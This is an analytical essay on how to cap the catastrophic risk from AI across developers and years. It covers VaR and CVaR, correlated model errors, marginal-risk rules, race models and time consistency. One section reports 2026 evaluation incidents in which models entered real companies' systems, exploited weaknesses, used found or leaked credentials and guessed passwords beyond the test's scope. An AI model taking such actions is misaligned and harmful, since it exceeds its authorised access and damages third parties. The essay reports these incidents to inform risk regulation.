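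Setting each mᵢ equal to the developer's VaR shows that the VaR of the total, at the sum of the tail levels, is at most the sum of the separate VaRs. This holds however the losses depend on each other and whatever the shape of their distributions. In Dowd's example of two independent 4% risks, each has a VaR of 0 at a tail level of 4%, so the combined VaR at a tail level of 8% must also be 0. It is, because the chance of any loss is 7.84%. VaR was not subadditive in that example because the test used the same 5% tail level for each risk and for the total.

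A uniform per-developer cap has the same flaw. Giving each of ten developers the full 1% guarantees only that the total stays below 10%. To keep the total within 1%, the regulator has to set a risk budget, which is a set of shares that add up to 1%. Each developer might get 0.1%, or the shares can be unequal, with one developer getting 0.55% and the other nine 0.05% each.

The limits on damage add up in the same way as the tail levels. Suppose that a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths and that each of ten developers has at most a 0.1% chance of causing one. The rule then guarantees at most a 1% chance that the total exceeds 10,000 deaths, ten times the intended figure. Each developer could cause 900 deaths every year without breaching its limit, for a total of 9,000. To keep the total within 1,000 deaths, the regulator would have to give each developer a limit of 100 deaths as well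 as a tail level of 0.1%. This problem doesn't arise if a catastrophe has one fixed size K, because every damage limit mᵢ can then be zero, and so can their sum.

This caution leaves more of the cap unused when the developers' failures are correlated. If the ten developers are independent and each uses its full 0.1%, the true total is 0.996%, which is almost the whole cap. If they always fail together, the true total is 0.1%, and the regulator could have allowed each of them ten times as much risk.

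Partial knowledge of the overlap can recover part of the difference. For two developers, P equals p₁ + p₂ minus the probability that both fail. For more than two, the regulator can pick one developer as a reference and subtract the probability of each joint failure with it:

P ≤ (p₁ + … + pₙ) − [P(1 and 2 both fail) + … + P(1 and n both fail)]

This holds because a failure at developer j adds a new catastrophic year only if developer 1 did not fail in that year. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.9% chance of failure in a year, and developer 1 has a 0.5% chance of failing in the same year as each of the other nine. The bound then falls from 9% to 4.5%. But the regulator would need to know those joint probabilities, and overestimating them would make the cap unsafe.

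### What shared causes do to the total

Developers may share training methods, suppliers, software and beliefs about what is safe. If the danger comes from not knowing whether a shared technique is safe, ten developers who use it face something closer to a single common risk than ten independent ones. The table compares four ways ten developers could each have a 0.9% risk. In the second row, a shared flaw affects all ten with probability 0.5%, and each developer also has an independent risk of about 0.4%.

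| How the failures relate | At least one fails | At least two fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Shared flaw plus independent causes | 4.4% | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| Independent | 8.6% | 0.35% | practically 0 |
| Never together | 9% | 0 | 0 |

Shared causes don't change the average number of failures per year, which is 0.09 in every row, but they concentrate the failures in fewer years, with more failures in each.

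Whether this is good or bad depends on whether the losses add up. Extinction can happen only once, so ten developers failing in a year is no worse than one failing. Only the first column matters in that case, and shared causes reduce the risk from 8.6% to as little as 0.9%. For harms that accumulate, such as attacks that each destroy $100 billion of property, the later columns matter too. Ten developers that always fail together have a 0.9% chance of destroying $1 trillion in one year, which is practically impossible if they fail independently.

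VaR can understate the risk of developers failing together. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.9% chance of a failure that causes a loss of K. At a tail level of 1%, their combined VaR is 0 if they always fail together, because the chance of any loss is below the tail level, but K if they fail independently. At a tail level of 0.5%, the ranking reverses, with a VaR of 10K if they fail together and still K if they fail independently. A regulator worried about harms that accumulate would therefore need a second, smaller tail level for the larger total.

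### Evidence that developers' failures are linked

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can measure how such catastrophes coincide, but researchers have measured how models' ordinary mistakes coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair, it looks only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

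On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models choosing at random among them would agree 33% of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on that leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict.

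Using models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. In a regression on the HELM data, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. But on the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and greater accuracy in one model added about 1.4. In both datasets, pairs in which both models were accurate agreed most. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly described any connection between them.

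These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once, so they don't give the joint probability that the bounds require. A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if 20 firms chose independently.

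In the study, each firm interviews an applicant with probability 25%, and the chance of at least one interview is about 80%, compared with 99.7% if the firms' decisions were independent. The dependence is strong, but the chance of at least one interview is still more than three times the chance at a single firm. Some of the dependence arises because firms choosing at random from 20 models will often choose the same one, so the result overstates the link between different companies' models. Rating résumés is also very different from causing a catastrophe. The study is better evidence against assuming independence than for any particular amount of overlap.

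Evaluators' errors can also be linked with developers' errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An inspector using AI graders to estimate each pᵢ could therefore underestimate several of them at once. These errors would not cancel when the estimates were added, and the sum rule holds only for the true probabilities.

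In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and these events had a common cause outside the models. Irregular, a company that several developers hire to test their models, ran tests in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a simulated target. A configuration error gave the test environment internet access, which it should not have had.

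The name of Irregular's fictional target matched a real domain in OpenAI's case, according to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's model mistook the real website for part of the simulation, exploited a basic weakness in it, and then found and used credentials to operate it. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports a similar coincidence of names in Google's case. Gemini entered three companies' systems, two with login details it found in public software repositories and one by guessing passwords. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic traced three intrusions to internet access that Irregular had provided through a "misunderstanding". Irregular said that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during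 testing* (Reuters, 2026).

An inspector who examined the four developers separately might have checked each one's models and safeguards without looking at the contractor. The shared error exposed all four, but their models did not behave alike. Google says that Gemini retrieved no information from the companies it entered, apparently because it recognised that it had reached the wrong systems, whereas OpenAI's model went on to operate the site. This is closer to the second row of the table, which has both a shared cause and separate ones, than to the first.

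Other incidents that summer had different origins. Reuters distinguishes the configuration errors from an earlier case in which an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests and found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. OpenAI says that in one of these two events, the model reused an access token for the software platform GitHub that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. One developer's failure therefore helped cause another's, and this kind of dependence can exist even between companies that share no technology or suppliers.

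None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and they can't be used to estimate a joint probability because nobody has published how many comparable tests passed without trouble at each company. Even the failures were hard to count. Anthropic first found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts of its tests, then discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026. A regulator therefore has good reason to expect some overlap between developers' failures, but no sound basis for estimating how much. The safe course is to add the tail levels in full and to plan separately for several failures at once.

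### Marginal risk

Some rules cap only a developer's marginal risk. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company deploying a system might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. Such a rule is appealing because a developer controls only its own contribution to the risk. Blocking a model would also prevent little harm if the information it provides is already available elsewhere.

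Critics of marginal risk reply that small additions from many developers make a large one. If ten companies each raise the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point in a month, the probability rises by ten points. A developer can also get around a limit on single additions by splitting a large one. Instead of releasing one model that adds two points, it could release four in succession that each add half a point. A monthly limit on the risk each developer may add would prevent this by counting the four releases together, but the total would still grow with the number of developers. The critics also compare AI companies to biological laboratories, arguing that a laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless.

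The critics' arithmetic is weaker on another point. They have argued that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one developer should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, so a dangerous total could not consist of negligible additions. A reply uses three developers to show otherwise. Each is 80% likely to build a superintelligence capable of killing everyone, independently of the others. Each has only a 10% chance of making its system safe enough by then. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent later unsafe ones, and all three are equally likely to be first. The chance of catastrophe is then 90% of the chance that anyone succeeds:

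| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total, whereas the critics' estimate would have given nearly 30 points. The reply is right about the size of the marginal risk, but its numbers strengthen the case against a marginal cap. The three developers are identical, so each can treat itself as the third and correctly report that it adds 2.88 points to the risk the other two would create anyway. All three would pass a cap of 3 points, even though the chance of catastrophe would be 89.28%.

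More generally, if developers cause catastrophes separately and removing one would not change how the others behave, removing developer i prevents a catastrophic year only when i fails and nobody else does. The marginal risks, each measured with all the other developers present, therefore add up to the probability that exactly one developer fails. For ten independent developers at 0.9% each, that sum is 8.3%, close to the true total of 8.6%. For developers that always fail together, the sum is zero, even if the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Marginal risk understates the total most when failures overlap, and the evidence on shared errors and shared suppliers suggests that failures do overlap.

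A marginal rule can limit the total if the regulator counts each developer's addition in order, starting from a world with no developers. In the example, the additions of 72, 14.4 and 2.88 points sum to the total of 89.28. The regulator would have to keep a running sum and stop approving developers when the sum reached the limit. Under any tolerable limit, it would refuse the first of these three. But the amount counted against a developer depends on when it arrives. The first developer uses up 72 points and the third uses up 2.88, even though their conduct is identical.

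Defenders of AI companies answer the critics differently. They say that people who work at these companies mostly believe their participation improves the odds, rather than appealing to a small marginal risk. The three-developer model can represent this belief if the third developer has a 50% chance of making its system safe while the other two still have a 10% chance each. The chance of catastrophe is then about 76%, down from 86.4% without the third developer, because it sometimes wins a race that a more dangerous developer would have won. The third developer's own chance of causing the catastrophe is about 16.5%.

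A per-developer cap of 1% would exclude this newcomer, while a marginal cap would admit it. If the other two will continue whatever anyone does, the marginal cap gives the better result. But a regulator with authority over all three does not have to take the other two's conduct as given, and would do better to stop them. The calculation also assumes that the other two will be as careful after the newcomer arrives as they were before.

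### When a new developer changes the risk of the others

Researchers have examined that last assumption with economic models of races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

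In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is δse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which it would do with probability 1/n anyway, so the cost is δ/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Below full safety, the chance of disaster is

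1 − μ/(en)

The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams, n, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a dangerous victory. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero, while five teams produce a 60% chance of disaster. The three additional teams bring their own risk and also lead the original two to give up most of their precautions.

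Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss per-developer caps, but their formula has an awkward consequence for them. Each team wins with probability 1/n, so each causes the disaster with probability (1/n)(1 − μ/(en)). With μ = 1 and e = 1:

| Teams | Chance of disaster | Chance that a given team causes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 16% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.99% |

As more teams enter, the total probability of disaster rises while each team's share of it falls. With 100 teams, each would satisfy a 1% cap on its probability of causing a disaster, yet a disaster would be almost certain. The total is exactly the sum of the shares because only one team can win, so no two teams can cause a disaster together. A cap on each team's marginal contribution would also fail, since the eleventh team raises the total by only 0.9 percentage points.

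The model also suggests a remedy, which is that the regulator could cap 1 − s, the probability that a project ends in disaster if it wins. If that probability were at most 1% for every team, the total risk would be at most 1% for any number of teams, because only the winner's risk counts. This assumes that the first AI ends the race. If ten developers can each go on to cause a catastrophe, their risks add up again, and a 1% cap on each project no longer keeps the total within 1%.

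In this model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability and when everyone knows all of them, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, meaning that capability matters much more than risk-taking, the formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. At μ = 1, the risk instead rises from 56% to 72%. Since a regulator cannot observe μ or e, the model is more useful for showing that entry can change every team's conduct than for predicting by how much.

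Two newer models also find that competition can sustain dangerous development. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and the risk of disaster depends only on the leading firm's technology. A firm continues as long as the proportional gain in its profits from further progress exceeds the rate of disaster risk. Under the paper's assumptions, this gain is larger when the firm's rival is more advanced, so competing firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

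In that model, the firm that is behind adds no direct risk. A regulator who measured its marginal risk while holding the leader's plans fixed would get zero, even though the leader may be continuing only because it has a rival. Both firms may even prefer to stop. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who in January 2026 both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, there is an upper limit on how far the firms go if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, in some outcomes neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

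The rule of adding tail levels still holds when developers respond to one another, because it applies to whatever probabilities they have after responding. But a new developer's arrival may invalidate earlier estimates, so a regulator would have to reassess the existing developers each time one entered.

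## Dividing a cap among years

A regulator who renews a 1% annual cap fifty times allows fifty separate chances of catastrophe. Risk accumulates across years much as it does across developers in a single year, except that some catastrophes can happen only once and people learn about the danger from year to year.

### A constant annual risk

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in a year, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is the same as for T independent developers in one year:

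1 − (1 − p)^T

| Annual probability | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 million |

Multiplying the annual risk p by the number of years T, as in the union bound, is accurate while the total is small, but for a 1% annual risk over a century it gives 100% instead of 63.4%.

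A cap on total risk has to be divided by the number of developers times the number of years. Ten independent developers that each run a 0.1% annual risk for ten years create a total risk of about 9.5%, the same as one such developer would over a century. To be sure of keeping the total within 1% for ten developers over fifty years, a regulator would have to hold each developer to 0.002% a year.

With any constant annual risk p above zero, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe shrinks towards zero over time. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of avoiding one for T years is at most e^(−pT). The chance of a catastrophe passes 50% after 69 years at 1% a year, after 693 years at 0.1%, and after about 69 million years at one in 100 million.

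### Caps that fall fast enough

Lasting survival is possible if the annual risk keeps falling. Let pₜ be the probability of a catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving every year is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and as long as no single pₜ equals 1,

the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite

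The inequality used above shows that the product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the annual risks, so if the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero. Conversely, suppose the sum is finite. From some year onwards the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so by the union bound the chance of surviving all of those years is more than one half. The earlier years are finite in number and each leaves some chance of survival, so the whole product is above zero. By the same inequality and the union bound, the total risk lies between 1 − e^(−S) and S. If the annual risks add up to 1%, the total is between 0.995% and 1%.

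Annual caps can fall towards zero and still have an infinite sum. If the cap in year t is 1% divided by t, the sum grows without limit, and catastrophe is eventually certain when each year's risk equals its cap. The cumulative probability of catastrophe is then about 5% after a century and takes roughly 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. For a government that plans in decades or centuries, the sum over that period matters more than whether the infinite sum is finite.

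A schedule that meets the condition starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth every year. The caps add up to 0.1% / (1 − 0.9), or 1%:

| Year | Cap for that year | Sum of caps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| 10 | 0.039% | 0.65% |
| 50 | 0.0006% | 0.995% |
| 100 | 0.000003% | 0.99997% |

A constant annual cap of 0.01% would also add up to 1% over a century. The falling schedule allows ten times as much risk in the first year, when developers know least about making their systems safe, and becomes stricter than the constant cap in year 23. It therefore relies on later governments to keep lowering the cap. If they froze it at its year-10 level, it would allow a further 3.8% risk over the following century.

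Tightening also takes more work over time. If each halving of the risk takes one more unit of safety work per year, this schedule adds a unit to the annual work about every six and a half years, and the cumulative work grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed. That assumption may overstate the work, since one good technique could cut the risk permanently, or understate it, since more capable systems may be harder to control.

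Some dangers come from a one-time event. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes the yearly chance of an AI disaster from the chance that a particular invention causes one. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that someone builds the first superintelligence, if nobody has yet, and that this first system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and is harmless otherwise. The annual risk never exceeds 1%, which complies with a 1% annual cap, but the cumulative risk reaches 32% after fifty years and eventually approaches 50%. Compliance with an annual cap in this case depends mostly on how slowly the invention is coming, so a regulator would do better to limit the 50% chance that the first system causes a catastrophe.

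### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses nuclear power to estimate an acceptable risk of extinction in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He argues that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year.

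He gave the upper end of that range, about one in 100 million per year, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He testified that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats.

The nuclear argument makes the limit for extinction only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. A regulator who scaled the limit by the number of deaths would set a far stricter one. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, the extinction of eight billion would be 800,000 times as bad, and the matching limit would be about one in eight trillion. Russell's figure is thus lenient by CVaR's standard, even though it is far below any estimate AI executives have offered of the actual risk.

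Russell concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The interview quotes estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm from Dario Amodei of Anthropic (25%) and Sundar Pichai of Google (10%), but these are not annual figures, so comparing them with an annual limit requires choosing a period. A 10% risk spread evenly over 10 to 100 years is roughly 0.1% to 1% per year, which is 100,000 to a million times the limit of one in 100 million. Dividing 10% by the limit without spreading it over years would give a factor of ten million.

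Russell's figure is most naturally read as a limit for all AI together, not for each developer, because he speaks of the extinction risk that the human race would accept, and an asteroid threatens everyone at once. His nuclear comparison is less clear, because regulators often set such limits for each plant, as with the British limit on deaths. He has not divided the number among companies. He told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to the US Senate, he proposed that developers prove their systems safe before release, but he gave no numerical threshold.

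Applying the cap to each developer instead of to all of them together multiplies the total risk allowed by the number of developers. If one in 100 million is the total and ten developers share it equally, each can have one in a billion. If each developer may use the whole figure, the total could reach one in ten million, which is the meltdown risk from which Russell started. Nobody can currently verify any of these numbers. When asked whether there is a reliable way to estimate extinction risk, Russell said that it is very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work".

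### Three meanings of an annual cap

"At most 1% in any year" can refer to three different probabilities. For a constant annual risk of 1% over a century, they are:

| Year | Chance that the first catastrophe comes in this year, seen from today | Chance of a catastrophe in this year, given survival so far | Chance of a catastrophe from this year to year 100, given survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
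| 1 | 1% | 1% | 63.4% |
| 50 | 0.61% | 1% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 1% | 1% |

The probabilities seen from today fall over time because the first catastrophe may already have happened. Their advantage is that they add up exactly, since only one year can contain the first catastrophe, and over the century they sum to 63.4%. But capping these probabilities at 1% per year is dangerously weak, because it allows developers to cause a catastrophe in half of all possible futures within fifty years. In year 51, 1% of the original futures is 2% of those that remain. In year 91 it is 10%, so people alive then could face a 10% risk that complies with the 1% cap. In year 100 it is all of the remaining futures.

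A cap on the probability of catastrophe given survival so far protects people in every year equally, so it avoids this defect. It is also the version an inspector can check, since each inspection takes place in a world that has survived. The formula at the start of this section gives the total risk this cap allows.

The effect of a limit on all future risk, which looks like the strictest of the three, depends on what happens when it is renewed. Suppose the regulator allows a total of 1% from now on, and developers use all of it in the first year. If a new regulator each year again allows 1% from then on, the limit becomes an annual cap of 1%.

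### Whether survival refills a budget

People disagree about whether such a renewal of the risk budget is a mistake. Supporters of risk budgets want to give each actor a fixed allowance of extinction risk, and each dangerous act would use up part of it, as emissions use up a carbon permit. Critics answer that the allowance should refill. Someone driving to a cinema on Friday might have a one in ten million chance of dying on the way. If they survive, the critics argue, they have lost nothing, and on Saturday they again have an entire future to risk. Supporters reply that the budget measures the share of possible futures that an act destroys, and survival in one future does not restore the others.

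The critics test the idea with Russian roulette. A player spins the cylinder of a six-chambered revolver before each of seven pulls. Adding the risks of the pulls gives 7/6, although a probability can't exceed 1. The actual probability of dying is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or 72%. The total also depends on how the game is described, because counting seven separate pulls gives 7/6 while counting a single game of seven pulls gives 72%.

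The supporters accept this arithmetic but reply that the gap is negligible for small risks. Seven risks of 0.1% add up to 0.7%, and the true total is 0.698%. The error is also on the safe side, since the sum overstates the risk. An accountant can remove the error by counting each pull at its probability of killing the player, as seen from the start of the game. The first pull counts as 1/6, the second as 5/36 because it happens only if the player survives the first, and so on. These probabilities add up exactly to the game's total risk of 72%, however the accountant divides the game.

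The same accounting shows how much a budget refills. Suppose that the total allowance is B, that an actor has used a, and that no catastrophe has happened. The part left over is B − a of all the original futures. The surviving futures are a fraction 1 − a of the original ones, so for the survivors the allowance is

(B − a) / (1 − a)

If B is 100%, the result is always 100%, so a player willing to accept certain death gets the whole budget back after each pull. If B is 1% and half of it has been used, the survivors have 0.5025% left, so surviving has restored only 0.0025 of a percentage point. The supporters are therefore almost exactly right for budgets of the size a regulator might adopt.

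The critics have the stronger argument about individual decisions. A past risk does not make the next one more dangerous, and a risk worth taking once may be worth taking again. The critics would replace the budget with a weighing of harms and benefits at each step. But supporters point out that actors who cannot coordinate would then take far too much risk, since each might accept a one in a thousand chance of destroying the world for an enormous personal gain. Successive governments are in a similar position. Each may judge correctly that one more year of development is worth its risk to the people then alive, yet together they can still exceed any total risk that the first government was willing to accept.

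Each year without a catastrophe is also evidence that the annual risk is low, and the critics are right that a budget should take account of it. Suppose a regulator thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, which averages to about 5%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the risk is 10% falls from 50% to 26%, and the average annual risk falls to 2.7%, although nobody has made anything safer. Estimated at the start, the probability of a catastrophe within a century is 55%, whereas assuming a constant annual risk of 5% would give 99%. Evidence from survival justifies a lower estimate of how much of the budget future years will use, but it does not restore what past years have used.

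### When next year's judgment conflicts with today's

News about a technology changes the risk estimates, so a rule reapplied each year may give results that conflict with its earlier ones. To prevent this, time consistency requires that if one risk will rate at least as high as another next year, whatever happens in the meantime, it must also rate at least as high today.

VaR does not meet the requirement. Suppose that good and bad news about a training method are equally likely next year, and that a regulator has to choose between two projects. After good news, neither project causes any harm. After bad news, project A has a 1.8% chance of killing 10,000 people, and project B is certain to kill 100. At a tail level of 1%, the VaRs in deaths are:

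| Project | Next year, after good news | Next year, after bad news | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Project A's VaR next year will never be lower than project B's, but it is lower today, because A's overall chance of killing anyone is 0.9%, which is too small to affect its VaR. A regulator who followed VaR would choose A now and prefer B after bad news. Cheridito and Stadje (2009), in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives*, prove that VaR is inconsistent in this sense and discuss how this can lead people to reverse their own decisions.

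VaR does pass a weaker test. A project that will comply with a probability cap next year whatever the news also complies today, and one that will break the cap whatever the news already breaks it today, because today's probability is the average of next year's possible probabilities. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) reports both results for VaR in general.

However, a project that complies with a cap today may not comply next year. Project A meets a 1% cap now, but its risk has an even chance of being 1.8% a year later. If the regulator can halt the project after learning that the risk has risen, it can prevent the harm. But if the project releases a model's weights, which nobody can recall, the regulator will learn of the breach too late to act.

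CVaR fails even the weaker test, although it is coherent. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007), in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, give an example with six equally likely outcomes and a tail level of two-thirds. After one piece of news, the possible results are a loss of 10 and gains of 12 and 14. After the other, they are a loss of 20 and two gains of 22. In both cases the worst two of the three results average a gain of 1, which is acceptable. Before the news, the worst four of the six results are the losses of 20 and 10 and the gains of 12 and 14, which average an unacceptable loss of 1.

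The same thing happens with rare disasters and a tail level of 1%. Suppose that a regulator limits CVaR to 1,000 deaths and that two kinds of news are equally likely:

| News next year | Possible harm | CVaR next year |
|---|---|---|
| The system is prone to moderate accidents | 1,000 deaths with probability 2% | 1,000 |
| The system is prone to rare large accidents | 10,000 deaths with probability 0.1% | 1,000 |

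The system will comply whichever news arrives. Today, the worst 1% of cases consists of the large accidents, which have a probability of 0.05%, and moderate accidents, which fill the other 0.95%. The CVaR is 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 1,000, or 1,450, so the system fails. The regulator would therefore reject a system it knows it will approve in a year. The conflict arises because harmless cases make up most of the worst 1% after the second kind of news and lower the average, while today moderate accidents take their place.

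Doubt about the probabilities can produce a similar conflict. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, describe a process that moves up or down twice and costs 100 if the two moves differ. The chance of moving up is the same at both steps, either 0.4 or 0.6, and a cautious assessor uses whichever figure gives the higher expected cost. Today the expected cost is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 with either figure, so the assessor prefers the process to a certain cost of 50. After the first move, in either direction, the assessor can choose the less favourable figure for the second move alone, and the expected cost rises to 60. The assessor would therefore accept the process today and regret it next year, whichever way the first move went. A regulator who had two rival models of AI risk and always used the more pessimistic one could make the same mistake.

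### Nested measures and their cost

A regulator can avoid these conflicts by working backwards. It first rates the risk as it will look next year under each possible piece of news, and then treats those ratings as if they were the losses and rates them today:

ρ_today(L) = ρ(ρ_next year(L))

With more years, the calculation repeats this step from the last year back to the present. Artzner and colleagues prove that a coherent measure built from a fixed set of probability models is time-consistent if and only if it satisfies this recursion. Cheridito and Stadje apply the recursion to both VaR and CVaR. The resulting nested measures are both time-consistent, but only nested CVaR is coherent. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) uses measures of this type to derive equations that let a planner solve a long problem under risk one period at a time.

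In the example with two kinds of accident, next year's ratings are both 1,000, so the nested CVaR today is also 1,000 and the contradiction disappears. But this is less than the plain CVaR of 1,450, so the nested rating is not always the more cautious one. Iancu and colleagues find that nesting the same measure is not guaranteed to give an upper or a lower bound on the plain rating. The regulator can guarantee an upper bound by using the worst possible loss at the final step. In the example, next year's ratings would then be 1,000 and 10,000, and the CVaR today would be 10,000, about seven times the plain figure.

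In other cases nesting is extremely strict. Suppose there is a 1% chance of bad news next year and, after bad news, a 1% chance of a catastrophe of size K. The overall probability of catastrophe is one in 10,000, so the plain CVaR at a tail level of 1% is 0.01 K. After bad news, though, the CVaR is K, and since bad news has a 1% chance, the nested CVaR today is also K, the same as for a certain catastrophe. With three such steps in a row, a risk of one in a million would also rate K. If the regulator reviewed that risk only at the beginning, it would rate 0.0001 K, so the rating depends on how often reviews take place. The managers whom Iancu and colleagues consulted felt that nested measures could be "overly conservative", and the nested rating can no longer be read simply as an average over the worst 1% of cases.

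This drawback is hard to avoid. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) reports that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, only the expected loss and the worst possible loss stay consistent when a planner applies the same measure at every date. A planner can instead keep today's CVaR as the goal and change the tail level as news arrives. In the accident example, the regulator would use a tail level of 1.9% after the news of moderate accidents and 0.1% after the news of large ones. Weighted to match these levels, the two ratings combine to give the original 1,450. But the right levels depend on the plan and its possible losses, so a regulator could not publish one schedule of tail levels for every developer.

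Of the two consistent measures, the worst possible loss would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of catastrophe. The expected loss is more useful for a catastrophe of fixed size K, since it equals K multiplied by the probability. A regulator can therefore budget in terms of probability. Today's total probability is always the average of the possible totals after next year's news, including the coming year's risk. Project A therefore uses 0.9 percentage points of the budget from the day the regulator irrevocably approves it, whether the news turns out good or bad.

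## Splitting a risk so that every part passes

A developer whose risk exceeds a cap can reduce the risk, or it can divide the same risk into parts that each fall under the cap. The second option is regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging a risk to pass a rule without reducing the risk. The firm that moved its two 4% risks into separate subsidiaries did this, but those risks were separate from the start. Mathematicians who study bank and insurance regulation have worked out how low the measured total can go when a company chooses how to divide its risk.

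### Ten slices of a 10% risk

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a loss of K, and the tail level ε is 1%. The loss is more likely than the tail level, so the VaR is K. Now picture 100 equally likely cases, with the loss occurring in cases 1 to 10. The company sets up ten subsidiaries and writes contracts under which subsidiary 1 bears the whole loss in case 1, subsidiary 2 bears it in case 2, and so on:

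| Case | Subsidiary 1 | Subsidiary 2 | … | Subsidiary 10 | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | 0 | … | 0 | K |
| 2 | 0 | K | … | 0 | K |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | … | K | K |
| 11 to 100 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 1% | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | K |

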